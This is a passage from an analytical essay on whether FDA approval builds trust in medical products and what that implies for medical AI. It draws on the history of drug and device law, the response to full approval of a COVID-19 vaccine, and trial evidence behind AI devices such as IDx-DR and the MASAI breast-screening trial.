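The result depends on assumptions that matter for AI. Carpenter and colleagues assume that users learn the test results, but note that in medicine published experiments often do not reach the people choosing between products. Users must also believe the regulator. If they think companies are fooling it or colluding with it, approval doesn't reduce their uncertainty or increase their confidence, although the regulator may still keep some bad products off the market. Carpenter and colleagues thought in 2009 that the FDA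 had already lost substantial public confidence. Carpenter's history of the agency, *Reputation and Power* (2010), attributes its influence over companies, doctors and Congress mainly to its reputation.

### How far a seal of approval should raise trust

Even a believable seal of approval should raise trust only to the extent that the test behind it is strict. Suppose companies develop 1,000 products, 300 good and 700 bad. With no test, a buyer who picks one at random has a 30% chance of getting a good one. The table shows that chance under three tests.

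| Test | Good products that pass | Bad products that pass | Chance that a passed product is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lax: passes 90% of good and 60% of bad products | 270 | 420 | 39% |
| Strict: passes 90% of good and 10% of bad products | 270 | 70 | 79% |
| Very strict: passes 50% of good and 1% of bad products | 150 | 7 | 96% |

The lax and strict tests treat good products identically, but passing the strict test should more than double a buyer's trust from 30%, while passing the lax one should raise it only to 39%. A buyer who sees only the word "approved" cannot tell which test the product passed. To trust the product the right amount, she or someone advising her has to know how strict the test was, and people often misunderstand what approval means.

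A strict test may also discourage companies from submitting bad products. In Carpenter and colleagues' model, a firm with a weaker product sometimes withdraws it after a failed experiment. If half of the 700 bad products never reached the strict test, the chance that a passed product is good would rise from 79% to 89%. A lax test would discourage fewer of these companies, because most bad products would pass it.

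The very strict test produces the most trustworthy set of products, but it rejects 150 of the 300 good ones, and patients who needed those products go without. The dispute about American drug law has largely been over whether the law handled this tradeoff badly.

### What the laws required

Congress built the American system in stages, usually after a disaster. In 1937 a company sold the drug sulfanilamide dissolved in a poisonous solvent, and the mixture killed about a hundred people, many of them children. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 then required companies to show the FDA that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked, before they sold it. If the agency didn't object within a set period, the company could start selling the drug.

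The 1962 amendments added a requirement to prove effectiveness through adequate and well-controlled investigations. They also required the FDA to approve a drug before it could be sold, where previously it had only to not object. The amendments were prompted by thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. President Kennedy gave a medal to Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer who had held up the drug's American application.

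The connection between thalidomide and the 1962 law is weaker than it looks. Thalidomide was a failure of safety, and the FDA had reviewed drugs for safety since 1938. The Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian research organization, points out that the agency had not rejected the drug when news of the harm arrived and might well have approved it eventually. It quotes two drug researchers who believe the 1962 rules would not have kept thalidomide off the American market. The Cato Institute opposes much of this regulation, but its account of the timing is accurate. If the episode raised public confidence in the FDA, the reason was probably the story of a careful official rather than a standard of evidence, which did not yet exist.

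Medical devices did not come under comparable rules until the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, passed after injuries from the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device. The law sorted devices by risk and required makers of the riskiest to give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness before sale. It let many others reach the market through clearance, which seldom requires clinical data. If Americans trust devices in general, they trust most of them without drug-style proof, which weakens the claim that such proof created the trust.

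### Whether public confidence followed

Carpenter and colleagues rely on consumption as evidence, although a measure of public trust in medicines before and after each law would be more direct. They cite the economist Marc Law, who found that when American states began regulating food, people ate more of the regulated foods. This roughly fits the theory, since a rule that only restricted sellers would be expected to raise costs and reduce sales. But the states set quality standards and tested samples rather than approving each product in advance, and the states that regulated early may have differed from the rest in ways the analysis did not capture.

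They also cite Law and Marks on professional licensing. In occupations where few minority workers had jobs and quality was hard to judge, licensing could help those workers because employers and customers could rely on the license instead of prejudice. This supports the general idea that a credential can stand in for knowledge people lack, though it is little evidence about drugs.

The history of drugs between 1938 and 1962 counts against the strong version of the premise. Companies had to show that a new drug was safe but not that it worked, yet they introduced many. *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman 1973) reports an average of 42 new chemical entities (drugs with an active compound not sold before) a year from 1951 to 1962, along with about 300 other new drugs, mostly new combinations of existing ones. Companies probably would not have kept launching drugs at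 this rate if doctors had refused to prescribe them without proof of effectiveness. Antibiotics also arrived in this period, and patients whose pneumonia cleared up in days had a reason to trust medicine apart from any agency's approval.

Defenders of the premise can plausibly reply that proof of safety already reassured people in the 1950s, or that the 1962 law prevented a collapse in trust after thalidomide. The second claim would be nearly impossible to confirm with data, because it concerns a collapse that didn't happen. The historical record is consistent with approval having contributed to trust in drugs, along with experience and the standing of doctors, but it doesn't show that approval was the main cause.

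### The cost of a strict test

Peltzman mainly studied the costs of the 1962 amendments. The average number of new chemical entities fell from 42 a year before the law to 16 a year between 1963 and 1970. Peltzman estimated that patients lost far more from effective drugs that companies never introduced than they gained by not wasting money on ineffective ones, although supporters of the law had hoped that most of the missing drugs were useless. The net effect was like a tax of 5 to 10% on drug purchases.

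The decline may have had other causes, such as the exhaustion of easy discoveries, and economists later compared the United States with Britain to isolate the law's effect. Carpenter and colleagues argue that any study that counts only the benefits of safety, such as Peltzman's, will be biased because it leaves out the value of people switching more confidently to better drugs. They are right that a full accounting should include this value, but they did not measure it either, and they say that whether approval's benefits outweigh its drawbacks is an empirical question.

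A later paper, *Peltzman Revisited*, estimates that accelerated vaccine approval in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. Those vaccines first reached Americans under emergency use authorization, which requires less evidence than full approval. If many people had insisted on full approval, as the strong reading of the premise suggests they would, much of the benefit of speed would have been lost.

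With the same tradeoff for AI, requiring drug-style trials would keep some useful tools from patients for years. Whether that delay is worthwhile depends partly on how much the trials would increase trust. Studies of how doctors and the public respond to evidence address this more directly than the history of drug and device approval does.

### How doctors weigh a drug trial

Unlike most patients, doctors can read a trial report, so researchers can test whether better evidence makes them more willing to use a product. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012) sent short summaries of trials of three invented drugs to 503 American specialists in internal medicine, and 269 took part. The researchers randomly gave each trial high, medium or low rigor by changing features such as randomization, blinding, the number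 of patients, how many dropped out and what the trial measured. They also varied whether the summary named a drug company as the funder, named the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, or didn't mention funding.

The doctors rated the more rigorous trials as better, had more confidence in the results, and were more willing to prescribe the drugs. This is close to calibrated trust, and it is probably the best evidence in this literature that stronger evidence increases clinicians' trust.

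The doctors also thought a trial less rigorous when a drug company had paid for it, and they had less confidence in it and were less willing to prescribe the drug. They had the most confidence in trials funded by the NIH. According to the Petrie-Flom Center (2012), a health law center at Harvard, company funding reduced credibility even for large, well-designed trials. This worried the researchers, who thought that whether doctors believe a trial should depend mainly on its rigor rather than its funding.

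The doctors' reaction is defensible because a summary leaves out much of what happens in a trial, and companies have published favorable results selectively. The funder's identity therefore gives some information that the description of the methods does not. The finding suggests that a company's own study of its medical AI would persuade doctors less than an identical independent study. FDA review could help if doctors see it as a check on the company, but it would help less if they see it as a summary of the company's claims.

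The design has limits. NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) notes that participants knew the trials were not real and that the study was about funding disclosures. This may have made them react more strongly to a disclosure than they would during a busy workday. Nearly half of those contacted did not take part. Participants also committed to nothing by saying they would prescribe a hypothetical drug.

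Later experiments on funding found weaker effects. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, a randomized study of Dutch psychiatrists, found that disclosing company funding for a trial of a fictitious antipsychotic made no detectable difference to how reliable or relevant they found the trial. They were more critical when the trial reported a positive result. Psychiatrists who saw drug company representatives found the trial more credible, and those with more scientific experience found it less so. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, also a randomized study, found no evidence of a large effect on general practitioners' confidence in a trial's conclusions. Doctors' suspicion of company money may therefore be less consistent than Kesselheim and colleagues' study implies, though these results do not contradict the finding on rigor.

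These experiments tested whether doctors respond to evidence they can read for themselves, and none included an approval. Most patients, and many doctors in a hurry, will see only that a product was approved. The COVID-19 vaccines are a large and unusually well-documented case of the effects of a change in approval status.

### The full approval of a COVID-19 vaccine

The FDA authorized the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine for emergency use in December 2020 and gave it full approval on 23 August 2021. The vaccine did not change in between, so the case comes close to isolating the effect of full approval on trust.

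A conjoint experiment run before any COVID-19 vaccine was available suggested that full approval would matter a little. In *Factors Associated With US Adults' Likelihood of Accepting COVID-19 Vaccination* (Kreps, Prasad and colleagues, 2020), 1,971 adults chose between pairs of hypothetical vaccines whose features varied at random. Emergency authorization instead of full approval lowered the chance that people would choose a vaccine by 3 percentage points. Raising its efficacy from 50% to 90% increased the chance by 16 points, and reducing the risk of severe side effects from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million increased it by 7. A recommendation from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, increased it by 9 points more than one from President Trump.

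The small effect of approval is unsurprising here, because participants could see the vaccine's efficacy and risks on the screen and could learn little more from its approval status. People seldom have such figures in ordinary life, so approval might matter more there.

Approval seemed to matter more when pollsters asked unvaccinated people about it directly. In a June 2021 poll, KFF (2021) found that 31% of unvaccinated adults, and nearly half of those who wanted to "wait and see," said they would be more likely to get a vaccine if the FDA fully approved one. KFF warned that these answers might reflect a general worry about safety, since only a third of the public knew that the vaccines had emergency authorization only. But 32% of unvaccinated people who did know gave the same answer, so the confusion does not seem to have inflated the figure. A week after the approval, Morning Consult's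 *Despite Full Approval of Pfizer's COVID-19 Shot, 3 in 5 Vaccine Holdouts* (2021) reported that half of unvaccinated adults said the lack of approval had influenced their decision, but 61% said they were still unlikely to get the shot in the next month.

Vaccination picked up after full approval. In *Full FDA approval of Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine had only a modest impact*, Cohen described a government analysis in which Pfizer doses rose 16% between 23 August and 3 September, from 575,000 to 668,000 a day. Doses of the Moderna vaccine, which still had only emergency authorization, rose 5%. Moderna doses had been growing faster than Pfizer doses in the weeks before, so approval probably contributed to Pfizer's increase. Doses of both vaccines started to decline after 4 September.

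Total doses, however, are a poor measure of how many people changed their minds, because they include second doses for people who had already decided. Bailey and Wilson (2022), in *Vaccine Uptake in the US After Full Food and Drug Administration Approval*, separated first doses from second doses. They used the American trend in the month before approval and the trend in Britain to estimate how many doses Americans would have received without approval, then compared this estimate with actual vaccinations up to 9 September.

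| Doses after approval | Expected without approval | Actual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All doses | 9.8 million | 13.2 million | +36% |
| First doses | 7.4 million | 6.2 million | −16% |
| Doses completing a course | 3.4 million | 6.1 million | +77% |

First doses, the best sign that someone has been persuaded, were about 1.2 million below the estimate. Bailey and Wilson suggest that some unvaccinated people distrusted government sources, or delayed taking another company's vaccine while they reconsidered their choice. They also suggest that approval reassured people who had misgivings after the first dose, or reminded people who had forgotten the second.

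The Delta variant may be a simpler explanation for much of the pattern. It was spreading that summer and frightened people into starting vaccination. Those who had a first dose in late July or early August were due for a second three or four weeks later, around the time of the approval but regardless of it. As the first alarm passed, new starts could have fallen back below the earlier trend. The estimates also depend on the method. When Bailey and Wilson left out the British data, the increase in all doses was 20% rather than 36%. It is safest to conclude only that approval produced no visible rush of new people, without inferring that it drove people away.

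Survey answers from newly vaccinated people fit this reading. In September, KFF (2021) asked people vaccinated since 1 June why they had done it. The major reasons they gave included the rise in Delta cases (39%), reports of local hospitals filling up (38%) and full approval (15%). Only 2% called approval the main reason. Many of them had got their first shot before the approval on 23 August, so the share citing approval may be higher among those vaccinated afterwards.

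Scherer, Parker and Gidengil (2022), in *COVID-19 Vaccine Uptake and Intentions Following US Food and Drug Administration Approval*, surveyed people in the two and a half weeks after the approval. Only 19 reported getting a first dose since then. Another 45 planned to get one as soon as possible, 244 were unsure or waiting for more data, and 224 did not intend to unless required. Scherer and colleagues suggest that people may have said they were waiting for approval because it sounded reasonable, or may have set a new condition once it came. The survey was small and covered a short period, but its results are what one would expect if many people had used the lack of approval to justify not getting vaccinated, rather than actually waiting for it.

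Concern about safety persisted after the approval. In *COVID-19 Vaccination Status, Attitudes, and Values among US Adults in September 2021*, 86% of the unvaccinated people who remained uncertain were worried about the vaccines' safety, 86% were worried about how quickly companies had developed them, and 79% were suspicious of government. Terrie Moffitt, a psychologist at Duke University quoted in Medical Xpress' *Some hoped FDA approval of Pfizer's COVID vaccine would convince unvaccinated Americans* (2022), thinks that long-standing mistrust of authority explains much of the resistance. Her evidence comes from nearly 1,000 people in New Zealand, where many of the hesitant had had bad experiences in childhood, and she assumes that Americans are similar. If she is right, government approval would reassure these people least, as Carpenter and colleagues' theory also implies.

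The case is still a narrow test of the premise. By June 2021, 65% of adults had already had at least one dose of a vaccine without waiting for full approval, and those left were the hardest to persuade. They had also had eight months to see what happened to people who were vaccinated, so the approval added little new information. And in Carpenter and colleagues' theory, confidence comes from the whole range of products that people encounter, nearly all of which have passed a review. One more approval would barely change that confidence, so a disappointing response to it doesn't show that the system as a whole fails to reassure people.

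Approval may also affect use through institutions, without changing anyone's beliefs. Altman (2021), in *How Full FDA Approval Could Spur Vaccination*, predicted ten days before full approval that its effect would be larger if employers used it to justify acting more aggressively. The share of workers whose employer required vaccination rose from 9% in June to 19% in September, according to KFF, although the Delta wave and political pressure could also explain the increase. A third of unvaccinated workers said they would probably comply with such a requirement, so some might have taken a vaccine they didn't trust. Hospitals could similarly agree to use only authorized medical AI tools. Authorization would then increase the use of those tools even if no patient had heard of it.

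## How much evidence stands behind authorized AI devices

A hospital that uses only authorized AI tools lets the FDA decide how much evidence is enough. That amount varies widely because American law sets one standard for drugs and several for devices. Someone who wants AI to meet "the standards of other medical technologies" might be asking for two large randomized trials or only a comparison with a product already on sale.

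### What companies must show for a drug or a device

Since 1962, the law has required "substantial evidence" that a new drug is effective, which must include tests in patients. Companies usually meet this standard with large randomized trials, choosing the main measure of success in advance. The FDA traditionally expected two such trials, but since 1997 the law has allowed it to accept one with confirmatory evidence. A drug trial doesn't have to show that patients live longer or feel better. The FDA approves blood pressure pills because they lower blood pressure, and it has approved many cancer drugs because they shrink tumors.

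The U.S. Code's *Classification of devices intended for human use* sorts devices into three classes by how much control they need. Class I devices, such as bandages, need only general controls, which include rules on manufacturing and labeling. Class II devices also need special controls, which the FDA sets for each type of device. Class III is for devices that sustain life, are very important for preventing ill health, or may cause unreasonable harm, when too little is known to show that general and special controls would be enough.

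| Route | What the company must show | Evidence from patients |
|---|---|---|
| New drug approval | The drug is safe, and substantial evidence shows that it works | Controlled trials |
| Premarket approval (class III devices) | Reasonable assurance that this device is safe and effective | Usually at least one clinical study |
| De Novo (new types of class I or II device) | General controls, with special controls if needed, give that assurance | Depends on the device |
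| 510(k) clearance (mostly class II devices) | The device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale | Seldom required |

Most AI devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance, which compares a new device with an earlier one, called the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If its technology differs, the company must show that the difference raises no new kind of safety question and that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. The company does not have to show that the predicate helps patients, and the predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with an older device. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, argue that gaps in evidence pass from one device to the next through these comparisons.

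A chain of predicate devices can also pass on a strict standard. The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for IDx-DR* created a new class II type, the "retinal diagnostic software device," and BioCentury's *AI diagnostic software gets FDA approval for diabetic retinopathy* noted that IDx-DR could serve as the predicate for later devices. Other companies have since obtained clearance for retinal tools on that basis. But the special controls for this type require clinical performance data, so a competitor can't rely on IDx-DR's trial alone. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) describes three prospective studies of one such competitor, AEYE-DS, in more than 1,200 patients. A doctor who knows only that a tool went through 510(k) therefore knows little about how well it was tested.

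Even premarket approval has a looser legal standard than drug approval. The U.S. Code requires clinical investigations of a device only "where appropriate," a qualifier missing from the definition for drugs. When the FDA specifies what data a company must supply, it has to consider the least burdensome way of getting them.

In Europe, a company puts a CE mark on a device to declare that it meets European Union law. Under the Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, most software that informs diagnosis or treatment also needs a certificate from a notified body, an organization designated by a national government to check devices. The company must write a clinical evaluation, which can use published studies as well as its own and does not always require a new trial. The EU's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, adds duties for AI in devices that need a notified body, including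 risk management, suitable training data, record-keeping, human oversight, and adequate accuracy and robustness. The Act set 2 August 2027 as the start of these duties for medical devices, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as 2 August 2028. Neither law generally requires a trial that measures patient outcomes.

### AI tools that need no review

Many AI tools that doctors use never go through any of these routes. Software for billing and other office work is not a medical device, and in December 2016 Congress also excluded some software that advises clinicians. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's client note, lists four criteria that such software must meet to be excluded. It must not analyze medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing. It must work with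 medical information, whether general or about a patient, and it must support or advise a health professional. Finally, the professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

IDx-DR fails at least two of the four criteria, because it analyzes photographs and no clinician reviews its reasoning. A program that lists treatments from published guidelines, with the relevant passages attached, would probably meet all four. Congress in effect exempted tools that doctors don't have to trust, since they can check the advice themselves. This is sensible if doctors do check, but the criteria don't require them to.

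The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption on 6 January 2026. Under the 2022 version, software that gave a single recommendation rather than a list of options did not qualify. The agency now says it won't enforce device rules against such software if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other criteria. For example, a program may suggest one approved drug for the doctor to consider, based on the patient's symptoms and history. The FDA takes the same approach to software that turns a radiologist's findings into a draft summary with a diagnosis, as long as the software does not analyze the scan itself. The FDA did not define "clinically appropriate," so companies have to judge what qualifies.

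Commissioner Marty Makary presented the revision as a way to cut unnecessary regulation, but Covington sees no fundamental shift. The FDA still treats software for time-critical decisions as a device, reasoning that a doctor in a hurry cannot review the basis for its recommendations. The guidance does not mention AI, so developers of medical chatbots for clinicians have to work out how the four criteria apply to their products, although the agency raised separate ideas for generative AI in 2026. FDA guidance isn't binding, and the agency's *The 510(k) Program* (2014) explains that "should" in such documents means recommended but not required.

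The exemption covers only advice to professionals. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that the agency's existing policies still apply to device software for patients and caregivers. In practice, the maker of a general chatbot can avoid these policies by saying that the chatbot is not for diagnosis or treatment, because whether a product counts as a device depends on what its maker intends it for. Most people who use chatbots for health advice are using products of this kind.

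The FDA relaxed two other policies in the same week. It said it would not focus its oversight on certain wellness products that take measurements such as blood glucose, according to the National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). On 7 January it withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, as Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) reports. The guidance had advised companies to show that a program's output is linked to the patient's condition, computed correctly, and clinically meaningful in the intended patients. The withdrawal changes no legal requirement, but it removes the agency's clearest general explanation of what clinical validation of software involves.

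A well-known model from the records company Epic predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hospitals adopted it without FDA review and before outside researchers had published a thorough test. In that test, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all inpatients, according to Abulibdeh and colleagues. FDA review or a careful trial by the hospitals might have caught these problems.

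### How many authorized devices have trials behind them

Abulibdeh and colleagues searched for public evidence on all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorized by 5 December 2025. They took trial registration numbers from the agency's online device summaries, looked up each trial on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's trial registry, and searched for publications. They linked only 34 devices (2.5%) to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward from enrollment. Twelve devices had results posted in the registry, and 12 had a peer-reviewed publication. Three devices (0.2%) had trials whose main measure was an outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or quality of life.

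Most of the 34 trials were small, and companies sponsored 32 of them. Nine enrolled fewer than 100 people, and another 16 enrolled between 100 and 500. The main measure in 28 trials was accuracy or another indirect measure, and only nine trials reported results for any subgroup, such as women or older patients. Radiology had the widest gap between authorized devices and registered trials, with 1,059 devices authorized and trials registered for three. The registry lists four of the 34 trials as retrospective, so the count of 34 prospective trials is slightly too high.

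In other ways the figures are probably too low. Companies often give the FDA test results that they never publish, and Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that they could not see these. They also could not read every device summary in full and did not look systematically for unregistered studies. A trial that began after authorization would seldom appear in the summary at all. The count almost certainly omits MASAI, the largest randomized trial of AI in breast screening. MASAI is registered, and it tested Transpara, which has FDA authorization and a CE mark, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. But MASAI took place entirely in Sweden, and none of the 34 trials counted is recorded as taking place in a single country outside the United States, though one has no known location.

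The analysis therefore shows that a doctor who starts from the FDA's summaries will seldom find a trial, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants public evidence to create trust. The same result is weaker evidence that companies did no testing. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied 903 devices authorized by August 2024 and looked for any clinical performance study mentioned in the public documents, a less demanding standard. Such a study could be a test on stored scans, which needs no new patients and which companies seldom register.

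| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled by August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| No information | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Of the devices, 56% had some reported clinical validation and at least 24% had none. Companies recalled devices without a study three times as often as devices with one, but the groups also differed in other ways. For example, products that combine software with hardware made up 29 of the 43 recalls. After adjustment for such differences, the estimated chance of recall within a year for a typical device with no reported problems was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the ranges of uncertainty overlapped almost entirely. A link between testing and fewer recalls is plausible, but 43 recalls are too few to establish it.

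### The trial behind IDx-DR

IDx-DR has much better evidence than most authorized AI. In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten US primary care sites between January and July 2017. Existing staff at each site, who had never photographed an eye, took the pictures for the software after four hours of training. Certified photographers then took wider-view pictures of the same patients' eyes and scanned the retina in depth. Three expert readers at a specialist center graded those images without knowing the software's results, and the software was judged against their grades. IDx paid for the study, and Abràmoff founded the company, but an outside firm locked the software and kept IDx away from it until the data were final.

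The researchers could fully analyze 819 patients. The software flagged 173 of the 198 with more than mild disease and cleared 556 of the 621 without it. After the planned statistical corrections, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom the test correctly clears) was 90.7%. To succeed, the trial had to show that true sensitivity was above 75% and true specificity above 77.5%, and it did so comfortably. The evidence that sensitivity is above 85%, as the researchers had hoped, is weaker, because the plausible range runs from 81.8% to 91.2%. If the software had been wrong about all 40 patients who lacked a complete expert grade, sensitivity would have been 80.7%.

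Most of the missed cases were relatively mild. The software flagged 37 of the 38 patients whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies, which used the same grading standard, in which eye specialists who examined patients directly caught only 33%, 34% and 73% of cases. But their own trial did not compare the software with doctors.

An almost identical version of the software had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory set of images. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop to 87% in the trial partly to the fact that ordinary clinic staff took the pictures, and partly to a stricter standard of truth, since the experts could examine more of the retina than the software could. Many authorized devices have been tested only on stored images, and some of those tests may also overstate accuracy, though not necessarily by as much.

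The trial had no control group, and nobody followed the patients to see whether those with a positive result went to a specialist, received treatment and kept their sight. Abràmoff and colleagues rely instead on existing evidence that early detection of retinopathy prevents vision loss. That reasoning is reasonable for a disease with effective treatment, and regulators often accept it for diagnostic tests. But it assumes that patients act on the result, which is less certain, since fewer than half of Americans with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye exams.

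### What an accuracy figure leaves out

Sensitivity and specificity measure how often the software correctly classifies people whose condition researchers already know. A doctor with a positive result needs to know how likely it is to be right, which also depends on how common the disease is among her patients. The table applies a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 91% to 10,000 patients at each of two clinics.

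| | 20% have the disease | 5% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 2,000 | 500 |
| Correctly flagged | 1,740 | 435 |
| Missed | 260 | 65 |
| Wrongly flagged | 720 | 855 |
| Correctly cleared | 7,280 | 8,645 |
| Chance that a positive result is right | 71% | 34% |
| Chance that a negative result is right | 97% | 99% |

At the clinic where the disease is rarer, two out of three positive results are false alarms, although the software is the same, because there are more healthy people to flag by mistake and fewer sick people to catch. The same calculation, applied to products instead of patients, showed that a lax approval test is less informative than a strict one. A blood test or a radiologist with the same sensitivity and specificity would produce the same numbers, so this isn't a flaw of AI.

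Both rates are realistic. About 24% of the patients in the IDx-DR trial had the disease, partly because the researchers began recruiting people with poorly controlled blood sugar midway through to get enough cases. Of the 500 analyzed patients they recruited without this targeting, 97 (19%) had it. A clinic that screens the same patients every year would expect a lower rate, since it has already referred the earlier cases to specialists.

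The doctor should therefore trust a positive result less at the second clinic and a negative result slightly more. She could not learn this from the phrase "FDA approved" or the accuracy figures alone. A patient with a negative result is less likely to have the disease than the published sensitivity suggests. The software misses 13% of people who have the disease, but only about 3% of negative results are wrong at the first clinic and fewer than 1% at the second.

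Researchers also can't learn from accuracy alone whether catching more disease helps patients. They have to follow people after the test, preferably with a comparison group chosen at random.

### The randomized trial of AI in breast screening

MASAI did follow people after the test. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this standard double reading or reading with AI. The software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read mammograms with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.

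*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the three analyses published so far. An interim analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Recalls for further tests were similar there, at 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without. The full trial found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without, about 29% more with AI, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings.

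Finding more cancers can harm women, because some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm if left untreated. Detecting these is known as overdiagnosis. The main outcome of MASAI was therefore interval cancers, those that doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. A good screening program should leave fewer of them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

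The MASAI trial was designed to show that AI was not much worse, which required ruling out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher with AI. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a plausible range from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore met its goal narrowly, but it has not shown that AI reduces interval cancers. Fewer interval cancers in the AI group were invasive (75 against 89), and fewer were larger or more advanced tumors (38 against 48). Both differences are encouraging but could be due to chance.

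AI found about 1.4 extra cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by about 0.2 per 1,000. Many of the other extra cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening, so those women gained an earlier diagnosis. Some of these cancers may have been overdiagnosed. Sánchez points out that none of the three analyses included overdiagnosis or breast cancer deaths as an outcome. Still, this evidence is far stronger than the FDA requires for software of this kind, and the funding came from Swedish public and charitable sources rather than the manufacturer.

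It is less clear how far the results apply to other settings. American radiologists usually read mammograms alone, so replacing a second reader with AI would not reduce their workload. The software has also changed since MASAI, which used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared that version with version 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found by screening, compared with 87.1% for the older one, with no real difference for interval cancers. The newer version looks better, but no randomized trial as large as MASAI has tested it.

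More trials are on the way. In November 2026, England launched one that should involve nearly 700,000 women over three years (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026). *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) describes another trial, in women whose mammograms were negative but whom AI judged to be at high risk. Those who received an MRI scan had an early detection failure less than a fifth as often as those who did not. Because AI had picked out the women in both groups, the trial mainly tested the scan.

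Randomized trials have also tested software for bowel cancer screening that highlights suspicious growths during a colonoscopy. Sánchez describes one with 685 patients, in which the software raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. In a second trial, with 1,058 patients, the share rose from 20.3% to 29.1%. Neither trial measured whether fewer people got cancer or died of it.

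### Below the drug standard or below the device standard

Authorized AI devices clearly have less trial evidence behind them than new drugs. Even if Abulibdeh and colleagues missed nine out of every ten devices with a registered prospective trial, three quarters of authorized AI devices would still have none, while practically every new drug has been through controlled trials in patients. The gap in evidence on patient outcomes is harder to interpret, because drug companies often don't measure them either. Abulibdeh and colleagues write that drugs and implantable devices cannot be adopted without proof of clinical impact, which overstates the rule for both. A drug can be approved for improving a blood test result, and some implants reach patients through 510(k) clearance, which doesn't require such proof.

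There is no good evidence that AI devices fall below the ordinary device standard. All of them met the legal requirements for their route, and most took the same route as other moderate-risk devices. Abulibdeh and colleagues had no similar devices without AI for comparison, so they could not show whether AI devices have less evidence behind them. The FDA says that few 510(k) applications need clinical data, which suggests that the lack of clinical evidence is long-standing and not specific to AI. Ren and colleagues found reported clinical testing for more than half of AI devices, so AI devices may even do better than average, although the FDA may not have been counting tests on stored scans as clinical data.

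That does not make the device standard adequate for AI. A tool that gives a diagnosis with no clinician involved can do more damage than a new model of a familiar instrument, and reviewers could reasonably require more evidence for it, as they did for IDx-DR. But an outcome trial for every tool would be impractical. MASAI needed more than 100,000 women and still couldn't settle whether AI reduces interval cancers. Abulibdeh and colleagues propose outcome trials with at least 2,000 patients after clearance. In breast screening, a trial of that size would produce about three interval cancers in total. It might be large enough for a sepsis alert, where many patients die, but for software that measures heart volume on a scan, a careful test of accuracy is probably enough. The rapid growth in authorized devices makes a trial for every tool even harder. *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled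 and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* reports that the FDA authorized 331 AI devices in 2025 alone, compared with 42 in the two decades to 2015.

If people came to trust scanners and blood tests because those met the ordinary device standard, any remaining distrust of authorized AI must have another cause, since authorized AI has met the same standard. Khozin's explanation, that clearance requires too little evidence to convince doctors, could still be right, because hardly any AI device has met the drug standard.

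## Where AI differs from a drug or a device

The argument for proof assumes that AI is similar enough to drugs and devices that the same kind of test would reassure people about it. *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow*, published in October 2025 by Angus, Khera and colleagues, made a detailed case against this assumption, drawing on a meeting that the medical journal JAMA had convened. Drugs and traditional devices usually go through development, evaluation, authorization and monitored use, in that order. Angus and colleagues think AI tools fit this path badly because the tools are broad and flexible, change quickly, and are hard to evaluate fully until clinicians are using them.

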